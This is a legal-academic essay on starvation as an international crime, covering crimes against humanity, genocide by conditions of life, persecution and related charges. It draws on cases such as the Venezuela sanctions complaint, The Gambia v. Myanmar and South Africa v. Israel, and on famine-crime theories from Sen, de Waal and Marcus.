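Suppose a government closes every road into a province of 400,000 people because its residents elected a separatist assembly. There is no fighting. The president promises to reopen the roads once the assembly resigns. Soldiers turn back food lorries, and people start to die in the third month.

The blockade meets the threshold without much difficulty. The president ordered it, so there is an active policy, and it kills people on a large scale in an organised way. The residents are a target even if he claims that his target is the assembly, because their hunger is meant to make the assembly resign. If there were armed rebels in the province, the residents would still be a civilian population, but he could say that he was trying to starve the rebels. Judges would then look at the kind of evidence listed in the Bemba judgment. Refusing to let children leave or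 to admit supervised food deliveries would count heavily against him.

Suppose a health ministry closes 200 rural clinics because they treat few patients and cost a lot to run. Its officials know that some villagers will die on the longer journey to hospital. The closures are almost certainly not an attack. The ministry's policy is to save money, and it would save just as much if every villager found another doctor.

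The closures might breach the villagers' human rights, but that alone would not make them an attack on a civilian population. Even a human rights complaint might fail because, as Kearney notes, governments can deflect such criticism by pointing to their small budgets.

Some additional facts could turn the closures into an attack:

- The ministry closes clinics only in districts that voted for the opposition, including some that are busier than the ones it keeps open.
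- It forbids charities to take over the buildings, although this would cost it nothing.
- A planning document lists the pensions that the state will no longer have to pay because elderly patients will die.

Saving money can't explain what the ministry did in the first two cases. In the third, the plan saves money partly because people die.

The case is less clear if the ministry merely learns that more people are dying than it expected and keeps the clinics closed. For extermination, that knowledge may be enough to make the later killings intentional. The prosecutor could also argue that the ministry is doing more than failing to act, because it ordered the closures and is keeping the order in force. The footnote on inaction would then not apply, but the villagers would still not be the target of the policy. An official may therefore have the mental state for extermination and still be innocent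 of it, because there was no attack on a civilian population.

By the same reasoning, it is doubtful that a governor who closes clinics and grain stores only to save money could be convicted, even if he knows that many residents will die. The prosecutor must also show that he was acting against them.

### Venezuela's case against American sanctions

Economic sanctions fall somewhere between a blockade and a budget cut. A government imposes them deliberately to put pressure on another country, but may say it has no quarrel with the people who live there.

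From August 2017, the United States restricted dealings with the Venezuelan government and its state oil company, PDVSA. In 2019 it added measures against oil shipments to Cuba and against Venezuela's central bank. It exempted humanitarian assistance. According to Alena Douhan, a UN special rapporteur who visited in 2021, the government's revenue had shrunk by 99%, and obstacles to food imports had steadily increased malnourishment. In 2020, the World Food Programme had found that 70% of Venezuelans reported that food was always available but too expensive for their incomes. The United States accused President Nicolás Maduro's government of profiting from a corrupt network that imported and distributed food.

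In February 2020, Maduro (2020) asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate "unlawful coercive measures" that the United States had taken since at least 2014. He argued that their combined effects amounted to crimes against humanity against the Venezuelan people. Venezuela was a member of the Court, but the United States was not. Six other countries in the Americas had referred Venezuela to the Court in 2018 over the conduct of Maduro's government.

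Venezuela's legal argument, which Akande, Akhavan and Bjorge examine in detail, began with the claim that unilateral sanctions violate international law. Venezuela cited the human rights covenants and the UN's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, among other sources. It then argued that economic policies which cause shortages of food and medicine can be an attack on a civilian population, relying on the North Korea inquiry and on Germany's deliberate starvation of occupied Poland. It added that the definition doesn't exclude attacks by one state on the population of another state that it doesn't control. The Venezuelan foreign ministry's *10 key points to understand the action carried out by Venezuela* says the sanctions serve an American policy of reversing the people's democratically expressed will.

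Akande and colleagues reply that customary law leaves states largely free not to trade with each other, and that a lawful act can't be an international crime. The Elements of Crimes support them by requiring conduct that is "impermissible under generally applicable international law". They also argue that a state's duties regarding food apply essentially to territory it governs or controls. Unlike the United States, North Korea was starving people on its own territory. Finally, they say sanctions aimed mainly at a country's leaders don't make its civilians the primary target, even if civilians suffer very seriously.

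The argument about territory is weaker than the other two. Crimes against humanity can have foreign victims, and a navy could deliberately starve an island's inhabitants by keeping out all food without controlling the island. Akande and colleagues themselves accept that, in extreme cases, sanctions could qualify if a state attacked a civilian population, for example by deliberate starvation, to weaken or overthrow that population's government. A political goal is therefore no excuse if hunger is the means of achieving it. But the argument about the primary target is strong if hunger is only a consequence of measures against the leaders.

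On 12 March 2026, the ICC prosecutor's office decided not to open an investigation into US sanctions on Venezuela. Justice Info's *ICC prosecutor shelves probe into US sanctions on Venezuela* quotes its conclusion that "the evidential requirements of causation and intent are not met". The office accepted that the sanctions "may have exacerbated" an already dire humanitarian situation, but it found no sufficient causal link to the alleged crimes, which included murder, deportation and persecution. It said the decision was unrelated to American forces' seizure of Maduro in January 2026.

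The decision rests on the evidence, so it does not rule out that sanctions could be an attack on a civilian population. Causation would be hard to prove in most sanctions cases, because the target country often already has economic problems and its own government also decides who gets food.

Venezuela deposited its withdrawal from the Court on 24 July 2026, which takes effect a year later, according to Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026). The prosecutor's separate investigation of Venezuelan officials over the repression of protesters can continue, because a state that withdraws remains bound by obligations that arose while it was a member.

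### Armed groups, companies and the Kenya dispute

The attack does not have to come from a government. The Statute also refers to "organizational" policies, and prosecutors have brought charges against members of armed groups such as the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda. ICC judges have disagreed about how much such an organisation must resemble a state.

The dispute arose in March 2010, when the judges authorised an investigation into the violence that followed Kenya's election of December 2007. Two of the three judges held that an organisation need not be state-like to qualify, and looked instead at whether it was capable of acts that "infringe on basic human values". Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. He thought an organisation must have some characteristics of a state, such as a hierarchy, a level at which it makes policy, power to discipline its members and the means to attack civilians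 on a large scale. He feared that the Court would otherwise try ordinary organised crime, which is a matter for national courts.

The majority's test is very loose, because almost any violent gang can infringe basic human values. The Katanga judges later improved on it by requiring the organisation to have enough resources to carry out the attack and structures that can coordinate it, though they agreed that it need not resemble a state. The debate continued in the Bemba case in 2016, when Ozaki (2016) set out her own view of the term "organisation" in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki*.

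For starvation, the choice of test will often make little difference. A group has to control roads, land or supplies to keep food from a whole population, and an armed group that can do this for months usually has most of the features that Kaul wanted. The result is less clear for companies. Suppose a private company owns the only waterworks in a city and shuts off a district for months to make its residents sell their land. The company has the resources and coordination that the Katanga judges required, but its lawyers could argue under Kaul's test that a business with no power to govern anyone is nothing like a state. If the company only disconnected people who hadn't paid their bills, the prosecutor would face the same difficulty as with the rural clinics, because the company's aim would be to collect money.

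Even if the company's policy was an attack, the ICC could not try, fine or dissolve the company itself. Article 25 of the Statute gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. During the negotiations, France proposed including legal persons, such as companies, but the delegates could not agree on it. The Court could try the directors who made the decision or an engineer who knowingly closed the valves.

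The International Law Commission's draft articles would leave the liability of companies largely to national law. Under draft article 6(8), each state would, subject to its own law, take measures "where appropriate" to make legal persons liable for crimes against humanity. The liability could be criminal, civil or administrative. A state whose legal system does not recognise corporate crime could therefore let the victims sue the waterworks for damages without prosecuting it.

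## Genocide, persecution, murder and other inhumane acts

A prosecutor who can't prove extermination, or who wants to include survivors, can charge several other crimes. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a protected group, but not an attack on a civilian population. Persecution, murder, torture and other inhumane acts are crimes against humanity, so the prosecutor must still prove such an attack and, at the ICC, the policy behind it.

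### Genocide by conditions of life

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts that amount to genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. The Rome Statute repeats the list. Starvation best fits Article II(c) of the Convention, which covers deliberately inflicting on the group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". The dispute over "calculated" matters less for genocide than for extermination, because the prosecutor has to prove an intention to destroy anyway.

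In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015, para. 161), the International Court of Justice explained that article II(c) of the Genocide Convention concerns methods other than killing by which the perpetrator ultimately seeks the death of the group's members, such as depriving them of food, medical care, shelter or clothing. In the Tolimir appeal of the same year, the Yugoslavia tribunal added that the prosecutor need not prove any result. *Starvation as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), a paper by a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), cites both rulings as authority that article II(c) includes starvation.

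An official can commit genocide by starvation before anyone dies. At the ICC, the prosecutor would also have to show that the official's conduct was part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group, or could itself have destroyed the group.

The intention to destroy is much harder to prove. Suppose a government diverts the only river out of a valley where an ethnic minority lives:

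- If it wants the minority to die out, this is genocide.
- If it wants the minority to move elsewhere, this is not genocide by itself, though it may be persecution or forcible transfer.
- If it wants the water for a city, and would have taken it from whoever lived in the valley, this is not genocide even if it knows that most of the residents will die.

International tribunals have generally required for genocide that the accused personally wanted the group destroyed. Some scholars have argued that knowledge should be enough, at least for subordinates who carry out someone else's plan.

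### Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during army operations in 2017. The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The judges considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths to be supported by the evidence. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

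Myanmar argued that its army was fighting terrorism, after Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017. The New York Times' *World Court hears groundbreaking genocide case over military campaign against Rohingya Muslims* (2026) reported that Philippe Sands, representing The Gambia, replied that the scale and organisation of the campaign went far beyond any military goal. Myanmar also argued that too few Rohingya had suffered abuse for this to be genocide. According to The National's *Rohingya targeted for destruction* (2026), Sands answered that the Convention sets no minimum number of killings.

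The International Court of Justice kept the strict test from its earlier cases, under which a state's undeclared intention to destroy a group must be the only reasonable inference from its conduct. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the judges added that this intention can exist alongside other aims, so the existence of a real insurgency did not rule it out. They relied on how soldiers selected Rohingya villages, the sexual violence, the attacks on children and the shooting of people already fleeing. The six dissenting judges accepted that the army had committed serious violations but, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain its conduct.

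These alternatives make genocide by starvation hard to prove, because governments that starve people very often want them to leave or submit. The best evidence against such explanations is probably how the government acts when it could achieve its supposed aim. A government that also blocks the roads out can't easily claim that it wanted people to leave, and one that keeps food out after a town has surrendered can't claim that it wanted a surrender.

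The International Court of Justice found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya through killing, serious bodily or mental harm and measures to prevent births. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the infliction of conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction as the one alleged act that The Gambia failed to establish. The court reached this result even though Myanmar had long restricted the Rohingya's access to food, healthcare and livelihoods, and its forces had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

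The Court has never found a breach of article II(c). In 2007 it examined the encirclement, shelling and starvation of Sarajevo and other Bosnian towns, but found insufficient proof of intent to destroy. In 2015 it held that Croatia had not proved the acts themselves.

### What it means to destroy a group

Before the Myanmar judgment, both sides accepted that the perpetrator must seek the physical or biological destruction of the group, according to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy*. The judges took a wider view. According to Aceris Law, they explained that a group can cease to exist without its members dying, for example through serious mental harm or the transfer of its children to another group. They still required one of the acts listed in article II, so destroying a group's cultural heritage is not genocide by itself.

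Alex de Waal had made a similar argument about famine a year earlier. *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* (de Waal 2025) treats starvation as something that happens to a community as well as to bodies. Hungry people sell their land, leave behind relatives who can't walk and turn away hungry nieces and nephews. Many never return home. De Waal notes that famine survivors in Sudan saw famine mainly as a threat to a way of life, and that in many historic famines migration changed the population more than death did. A group may therefore cease to exist as a community even though most of its members are alive.

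This is persuasive as sociology, but it fits poorly with article II(c), which refers to "physical destruction". Article II(b), on serious bodily or mental harm, may be more useful. In the Myanmar case, the judges found such harm partly in the circumstances of displacement, including family separation, dangerous journeys and the inability to return. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* reported that The Gambia's lawyers had also included food shortages on the way to Bangladesh. A future applicant could argue that prolonged starvation does at least as much harm to people's ability to lead normal lives.

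Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the Court's new, wider approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Starvation cases would make the problem worse, since almost every severe famine breaks up families and villages. The breakdown of a community can show how much harm a famine did, but judges would still need separate evidence that somebody intended to destroy the group.

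### Gaza

South Africa brought its case against Israel in December 2023. It alleges, among other things, that Israel inflicted destructive conditions of life on Palestinians in Gaza by depriving them of food, water, medical care and shelter. The Court has not decided whether this was genocide. Daily Maverick's *Don't hold your breath* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the Court found it plausible that "at least some of the rights" of Palestinians under the Convention were at risk. The Court ordered Israel that month to take steps to prevent genocide, and issued further orders in March and May.

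To show intent, South Africa relies on both the conduct of the war and statements by Israeli leaders. The Court's first order quoted one of these statements, Gallant's announcement on 9 October 2023 of a "complete siege" with "no electricity, no food, no fuel". Israel says it was defending itself. South Africa replies that self-defence is never a defence to genocide, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case Against Israel*. Diana Buttu, a former Palestinian Authority spokesperson, argues in The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case* that Israel's failure to follow the Court's orders is further evidence of intent. Jeles (2026) reports in *South Africa submits filing to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with its rulings* that South Africa submitted a new filing on non-compliance in August 2026.

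Israel denies that it intended to destroy Palestinians as a group. Its written defence of March 2026 is confidential, but JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa's 'blood libel' genocide case* outlines it. Israel says that it aimed to eliminate Hamas's military and governing capabilities and bring the hostages home, and that it made "extraordinary efforts" to reduce harm to civilians and let in aid. It accuses Hamas of using Gazans as human shields and argues that the Court has no jurisdiction.

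After the Myanmar judgment, Israel can't win just by proving that it had military aims. Its argument about aid is stronger, because a state that wants a population to die has no obvious reason to feed it. South Africa could answer with de Waal's point that rations can be part of an operation to destroy a society. The judges would then have to consider how much food entered, whether it was enough to live on, and whether Israel let it in willingly or under pressure. The ICC's warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant don't settle this, since none of the crimes in them requires intent to destroy a group.

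A ruling is years away because South Africa's next written argument is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029. The Myanmar judgment does not bind the Court in this case, but the judges will probably follow its reasoning unless they find a good reason not to.

### Persecution

Under the Rome Statute, persecution means intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights, in breach of international law, because of the identity of their group. It requires neither intent to destroy the group nor any deaths. The Statute also protects more groups than the Genocide Convention does, including political, cultural and gender groups, so a government that starves opposition voters can be committing persecution.

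Discrimination in food policy can be easy to document, because officials have to write down who gets what. In his 1944 book on occupied Europe, Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who invented the word "genocide", reproduced German ration tables in which Jews received by far the least. De Waal calls this part of the book thinly documented, but such a table would be useful to a prosecutor because it shows both the deprivation and the reason for it.

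At the ICC, the prosecutor must also connect the persecution with another crime in the Statute. Suppose a government at peace gives ration cards only to members of the ruling party. If everyone else only eats worse, there may be no connected crime. If some starve to death, the connected crime could be murder, and if people survive but suffer greatly, it could be other inhumane acts.

The crime of persecution does not cover starving everyone equally. A minister could argue that a province went hungry because it was remote, not because a minority lives there. Judges could test this claim by checking whether equally remote provinces where the majority lives also went hungry.

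### Murder

Murder requires only one death, so a prosecutor can build a case around a few victims whose medical records are clear. This helps when total mortality is disputed. In the Gaza warrants, the ICC judges accepted murder by malnutrition and dehydration but not extermination.

The required mental state depends on the court. If an official taking part in a wider attack on the residents closes the water main knowing only that the tanker lorries might not come, courts could differ on whether she has that mental state.

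- **The ICC** would probably acquit her of murder, because article 30 requires more than recklessness.
- **The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals** did not insist on knowledge that death would follow. She might be guilty there if she meant the residents to suffer serious harm from thirst and should have known that some might die.
- **The Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia** accepted *dolus eventualis* and applied it to deaths from hunger, illness and exhaustion at forced-labour sites. In 2016 its appeal judges refused to apply it to extermination.
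- **National courts** apply their own law. German law, for example, generally treats accepting a foreseen risk as a form of intent.

The ICJ used yet another formula in the Myanmar case. For killing as an act of genocide, it was enough that the perpetrator knew death was a "likely consequence", a lower standard than virtual certainty. This does not make genocide easy to prove, because the intention to destroy the group is a separate requirement.

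The lawfulness of a siege may also matter differently for murder and genocidal killing. Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a killing can be an act of genocide even if it complied with the laws of war, though compliance may be evidence about intent. He thinks the position is probably different for murder as a crime against humanity. If he is right, a besieger could defend against a murder charge by showing that the laws of war allowed him to keep supplies out.

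### Torture

Starvation can cause the severe pain or suffering that torture requires. But article 7 of the Rome Statute also requires the victim to be "in the custody or under the control of the accused". A prison governor who withholds food from inmates can meet this requirement. ABILA points out that the requirement excludes broader forms of starvation, such as blocking aid to a population or destroying its farms.

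A prosecutor could argue that residents of a sealed town are under the besieger's control, since the besieger decides whether they leave and what they eat. Dannenbaum compares siege starvation to torture on the related ground that it turns people's bodily needs against their loyalty to one another. The moral comparison is good, but it is a poor basis for a charge because the besieger doesn't control the residents' daily lives as a jailer does. The case for control is even weaker in most famines, because the victims live in their own homes and can move about.

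The ICC's elements for torture as a war crime do not include the custody condition. They instead require a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or coercion. This could help prosecutors in some sieges, but the war crime does not apply in peacetime.

### Other inhumane acts

The last crime listed in article 7 covers acts "of a similar character" to the others that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. It is the most useful charge for harm to people who survived. If a governor closed clinics and grain stores as part of an attack on civilians, the prosecutor could charge him for the suffering of the malnourished children who lived, without proving that he discriminated against them or held them in custody. Under article 30, it should be enough that he knew the closures would cause great suffering.

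ABILA notes that as early as the late 1940s, the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, asked in a memorandum whether depriving people of their means of sustenance might be an "inhumane act".

The usual objection to the category of "other inhumane acts" is that it is too vague. People should be able to know in advance what is criminal, and "inhumane" could describe a cruel welfare reform as well as a blockade. The Statute reduces the problem by requiring that the act cause great suffering and be similar to crimes such as murder, enslavement and torture, but it doesn't specify how similar.

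UN investigators have applied the category of "other inhumane acts" to starvation. In September 2022, a UN commission on Ethiopia found reasonable grounds to believe that the federal government and its allies had committed persecution and other inhumane acts by denying and obstructing aid to Tigray. The government rejected the report. In 2019, the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar reached similar conclusions about the Rohingya who remained in the country, where restrictions on movement kept many of them from their fields, markets and aid. In both cases, officials kept a population from food over a long period while they could see the effects.

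These findings are good evidence against the claim that nobody can tell what the category covers, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is unfair to defendants, because the investigators did not have to prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The ICC convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, of forced marriage as an other inhumane act, although the Statute does not mention forced marriage. A court could more easily justify treating mass starvation the same way, since the Statute already names deprivation of food as a means of extermination.

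### The crimes compared

The table shows the requirements at the ICC. It lists extermination, persecution, murder, torture and other inhumane acts as crimes against humanity, so each also requires an attack on civilians.

| Crime | Armed conflict | Deaths | Targeted group | Required intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation as a method of warfare | Required | Not required | Civilians | To starve civilians as a method of warfare; lawyers dispute whether knowledge is enough |
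| Extermination | Not required | Required, as part of a mass killing | Any civilians | To cause the deaths, or probably knowledge that they will follow |
| Genocide by conditions of life | Not required | Not required | A national, ethnical, racial or religious group | To destroy the group as such, in whole or in part |
| Persecution | Not required | Not required | A group singled out on political, ethnic, religious, gender or similar grounds | To deprive people of fundamental rights because of the group's identity |
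| Murder | Not required | At least one | Any civilians | To cause death, or virtual certainty that it will follow |
| Torture | Not required | Not required | People in the accused's custody or control | To inflict severe pain or suffering |
| Other inhumane acts | Not required | Not required | Any civilians | To cause great suffering or serious injury, or virtual certainty that it will follow |

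## What scholars mean by a famine crime

Lawyers who write about starvation usually start with an existing crime and ask which famines it covers. Research by economists and historians into why people starve in famines led a few scholars to propose a separate famine crime, which would in some respects cover more than the Rome Statute does.

### From bad harvests to political choices

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, and that this can happen even where there is enough food. He called these means "entitlements", which include what people can grow, what they can buy with their wages or property, and what the state owes them.

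A herder, for example, may live mainly on grain, which she buys by selling two goats a month. If a drought halves the price of a goat and doubles the price of grain, she has to sell eight goats for the same amount of food, and her herd will soon be gone. Merchants in the nearest town may have full stores the whole time. Sen found a similar pattern in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973, where food prices rose little and some food left the province, because starving people had no money to buy it. In Bangladesh in 1974, more food was available per person than in the years just before and after, but floods had put many farm labourers out of work.

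Sen's theory explains how people lose access to food, but not whether anyone has wronged them. As he acknowledged, it deals with legal ways of owning and exchanging food, so it leaves out soldiers who loot a granary. Alex de Waal criticised the theory partly for this omission, since violence was central to many of the African famines he had studied.

De Waal's 1997 book *Famine Crimes* treats modern famine as a political act. Governments have long known how to prevent famines, for instance by watching prices, offering paid public work and moving grain, and De Waal wrote that "for almost a century there has been no excuse for famine." He argued that famines still happen because rulers cause them or expect no political consequences for letting them happen.

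Botswana and Sudan are often compared. Both suffered severe droughts in the 1980s, but Botswana's elected government prevented a famine and Sudan's military ruler did not. This supports de Waal's argument, although Botswana also had diamond revenue and only about a million people to feed.

### Marcus's four degrees

De Waal was mainly making a political accusation. The legal scholar David Marcus turned it into a proposal for criminal law in *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003). He coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates famine or helps to create it, and sorted such conduct into four degrees. As with murder in American law, the first degree is the worst:

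- **Incompetence (fourth degree).** A weak or corrupt government faces a drought or a price shock and can't respond effectively.
- **Indifference (third degree).** A government may have the means to respond, but it ignores the hunger.
- **Recklessness (second degree).** A government's own policies cause a famine, and it continues them despite evidence of the result.
- **Intent (first degree).** A government uses hunger as a weapon against people it wants to be rid of.

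Marcus would punish only reckless and intentional conduct. By his definition, an official acts recklessly by ignoring evidence that policies he is responsible for are starving a significant number of people. An official acts intentionally by knowingly creating, inflicting or prolonging conditions that contribute to such starvation. Marcus writes about government officials because they are the most likely to have the necessary power and resources, but he would apply the same rules to a rebel commander.

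Neither crime requires an armed conflict, a protected group or an attack on a civilian population. A prosecutor would need to prove only mass starvation, the accused's contribution to it, and what the accused knew or ignored.

The line between indifference and recklessness depends on whether the government caused the famine. A government that does nothing when the rains fail is indifferent, while one whose grain quotas caused the shortage is reckless. But a drought's effect on people depends heavily on how their society is organised, as Sen and the economist Jean Drèze wrote in a passage that Marcus cites. If a government spent ten years taxing farmers until they had no reserves, it can call the next famine a natural disaster, a prosecutor can call it the result of policy, and both may be partly right.

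### Ethiopia, 1983–1985

The Ethiopian famine of 1983–1985 shows how hard it can be to assign a famine to one degree. The Derg, a military government eventually led by Mengistu Haile Mariam, had ruled since 1974, when public anger over an earlier famine helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie. Estimates of the deaths in 1983–1985 range from about 400,000 to a million. Marcus points out that the famine was worst in regions with separatist movements, though many foreigners remember it as the result of drought.

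The government's farm policies helped cause the famine. The Derg put land and labour into state farms and gave peasants little reason to grow a surplus. Jason Clay and Bonnie Holcomb, whose 1985 study Marcus cites, estimated that food production fell by between half and two-thirds after the Derg took power. They relied on interviews with refugees, so the figure may be too high for the whole country. The human rights group Africa Watch concluded that the famine was well under way before the drought began.

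The leaders also had plenty of information about the famine. Dawit Wolde Giorgis, who ran the government's relief commission, later wrote that by 1985 anyone who wanted to know about the crisis could have read about it in the commission's reports. He also described a planning meeting that year at which the Derg prepared to continue the economic policies that had led to the famine. This conduct is close to a textbook example of recklessness as Marcus defines it.

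In the northern region of Tigray, by contrast, the army was fighting rebels who lived among the villagers and moved, in their own phrase, "like a fish through water". The army attacked markets and restricted trade and travel. Being able to travel matters a great deal in a famine because it lets people trade, look for work, gather wild food or ask relatives for help. Ethiopia's foreign minister, Tibebu Bekele, told an American diplomat that "food is a major element in our strategy against the secessionists".

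The same government therefore seems to have been reckless in its farm policy and to have used starvation deliberately in its war. A trial would have to separate the two, because an agriculture minister who ignored the relief commission's reports may have had no part in the attacks on markets.

### Knowledge or a wish to exterminate

Marcus's definition of an intentional famine crime requires only that the official acted knowingly, but his explanation describes someone determined to exterminate people through famine. An official can easily act knowingly without being determined to exterminate anyone.

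The generals in Tigray show why it matters whether the most serious famine crime requires a determination to exterminate or only knowledge that people will starve. Tibebu Bekele described a strategy for defeating secessionists, which isn't the same as a plan to kill villagers. If knowledge is enough, a general who closed the markets knowing that villagers would starve committed the most serious crime. If he had to be determined to exterminate them, he committed at most the reckless one, like a minister who didn't read his reports. The same problem arises with the Soviet leaders who exported grain in 1932 and 1933 while Ukrainians starved, since they could say they wanted to pay for industry.

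Lawyers have the same dispute about the word "calculated" in the definition of extermination. The dispute matters less in Marcus's scheme, because an official who escapes the charge based on intent would still face the one based on recklessness. But its resolution would affect his sentence and the blame attached to his conviction. It would also determine how much of Marcus's proposal could work at the ICC, which generally accepts knowledge but not recklessness as the mental element of a crime.

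Knowledge is a better test than intent to exterminate, because a definition should prevail over an explanation of it. A crime limited to people with that intent would also add little to the crimes of genocide and extermination. It would exclude most of the officials de Waal had in mind, who wanted to win a war or stay in power and accepted that people would starve.

### Why Marcus does not rely on the right to food

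Marcus does not base famine crimes on the right to food because the duties it places on states are loose, even though governments have endorsed it more often than most other human rights. Under the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights, states need only make gradual progress within their means, whereas under its companion covenant on civil and political rights they undertake to "respect and to ensure" the rights it contains. In the early 2000s, about twenty national constitutions mentioned the right to food, and only a few countries had passed laws to make it effective. Some lawyers doubted that it was an established right.

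A vague duty on a state can support a critical UN report but is a poor basis for imprisoning someone. The accused could not have known how much progress was enough, and he could always blame a shortage of money. Marcus relies instead on the law on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. He argues that this law already prohibits the conduct he wants to punish, but that the rules are scattered among several definitions written with other atrocities in mind. A new text would therefore mainly gather existing law in one place.

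That claim is doubtful for recklessness. It was easier to defend in 2003, four years after trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal had accepted recklessness for extermination. The ICC has since insisted on virtual certainty, which makes the claim much harder to defend. If an official merely took a serious risk with people's food, Marcus's crime would often be new law, and a court could not fairly apply it to anything the official did before states adopted it.

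The term "recklessness" makes the gap sound larger than it is, however. Marcus's typical reckless official carries on despite evidence that people are starving. If he believes the evidence, he knows what will follow, so the ICC's ordinary rule on intent should cover him. The difficult case is a minister who sends reports back unopened because she suspects what they contain. Judges might infer that she knew, but they would have to acquit her if they thought she had managed not to find out.

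Some indifference arguably deserves punishment too. A president might have full grain stores, working roads and a reliable report that 20,000 people in one district will die by spring, yet do nothing because the district has no votes to offer him. Marcus would place him below the threshold because his policies did not cause the hunger. But criminal law already punishes parents who let their children starve, because parents have a duty to feed them. A government that controls the only large food reserve in a district is in a fairly similar position.

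The argument against criminalising indifference is mostly practical. An indifferent government is hard to distinguish from an incompetent one, particularly in a poor country where ministries lack staff and records. Judges would have to decide whether a treasury could have afforded more relief. Officials who feared prosecution might also hide a famine instead of asking for help. These are good reasons not to criminalise indifference in general, but they don't apply to a president who had full grain stores, the means to deliver the food and information about the famine. A narrow crime that required proof of all three would be fairer than Marcus's blanket exemption.

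### Howard-Hassmann's treaty

In *State Food Crimes* (2016), the Canadian human rights scholar Rhoda Howard-Hassmann takes a broader approach, considering policies that cause malnutrition as well as famine. Besides North Korea, her main modern cases are Zimbabwe, Venezuela, and the West Bank and Gaza. She also stresses that people need civil and political rights to protect their food supply. Farmers need secure property rights, and journalists must be free to report hunger before it becomes a famine.

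Her book ends by arguing for a new international treaty on the right to food. A treaty could turn the covenant's general aspiration into specific prohibitions, such as a ban on confiscating food from hungry people. This would answer Marcus's main objection to the right, that nobody can tell exactly what it requires. It would also cover governments that leave millions malnourished without causing the mass deaths required for the crime of extermination.

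The weakness of her proposal is enforcement. North Korea joined the 1966 covenant in 1981, but membership did little for the people who starved in its famine of the 1990s. Governments that use food to control people would probably stay out of a stricter treaty, or join only if no court could hear complaints. The treaty might still be worthwhile in countries with independent judges, who could use it to strike down a harmful policy early.

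### Nine reasons to starve people

Marcus classifies officials by their state of mind, whereas Conley and de Waal ask what they are trying to achieve. Dannenbaum lists the nine purposes that they identify, which fall roughly into four groups:

| What the people in charge want | Purposes on Conley and de Waal's list |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Extermination or genocide |
| Control | Weakening a population, gaining territory, flushing people out, punishment |
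| Resources | Theft or material extraction, extreme exploitation, provisioning a war |
| A new society | Comprehensive social transformation |

Only extermination or genocide requires people to die. A ruler who wants control needs them to suffer, submit or leave, but one who wants resources may not even need them to suffer. An army that takes a village's harvest to feed its soldiers gets the same amount of grain whether the villagers starve or find other food. Exploitation is different because hungry workers will accept conditions that well-fed workers would refuse, so an overseer may deliberately keep them hungry.

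The purposes often overlap. In 1941 German officials planned to feed their army from conquered Soviet land and expected tens of millions of people there to starve. They wanted the food, but they also regarded many of the victims as racially inferior and unneeded. In Ethiopia, the government imposed grain quotas to extract resources, closed markets in Tigray to defeat the rebels, and set up state farms as part of a plan to transform society.

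Purpose also affects which crime a prosecutor can prove. The war crime of starvation easily covers starving a town to make it surrender, because the attacker uses hunger to force the surrender. Taking grain for revenue is harder to fit into any existing crime. Someone who takes a village's last food may know that the villagers will die, but their deaths do nothing to further the plan, so the prosecutor has to rely on what the perpetrator knew.

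### Slow killing or a kind of torture

Scholars also disagree about what makes deliberate starvation wrong. According to Dannenbaum, lawyers usually see the starvation war crime as a form of attack on civilians. On this view, it is like bombing a market, except that the deaths come more slowly, and one scholar he quotes calls starvation "death in slow motion".

If killing is the basic wrong, a separate crime of starvation needs a justification. The best one is that deaths from starvation are hard to trace to the person who caused them. Dannenbaum gives two examples. Appeal judges at the Khmer Rouge tribunal overturned a finding of extermination over the starvation of people during mass forced transfers, because the evidence did not establish a link between the deprivation and large-scale death. A UN commission that examined the siege of Sarajevo in the 1990s found that supplies were extremely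 limited but saw no sign that anyone had died for lack of them, so it thought a conviction for starvation was unlikely. A separate crime based on danger instead of death avoids this problem.

More troublingly, if death is what matters, as the killing account holds, the slowness of starvation can seem to count in the starver's favour, because he can say at every stage that he hoped for a surrender before anyone died. The lawyer Françoise Hampson has argued that a besieger may let civilians go significantly hungry without starving them, since "starvation is starvation, it is not hunger".

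Dannenbaum rejects this even on its own terms. Blockades rarely work before people have suffered badly, so a commander's hope for an early surrender is often not credible. Judging each day's decision separately is also misleading because it ignores the suffering so far. Civilians do not lose their protection by staying in their homes.

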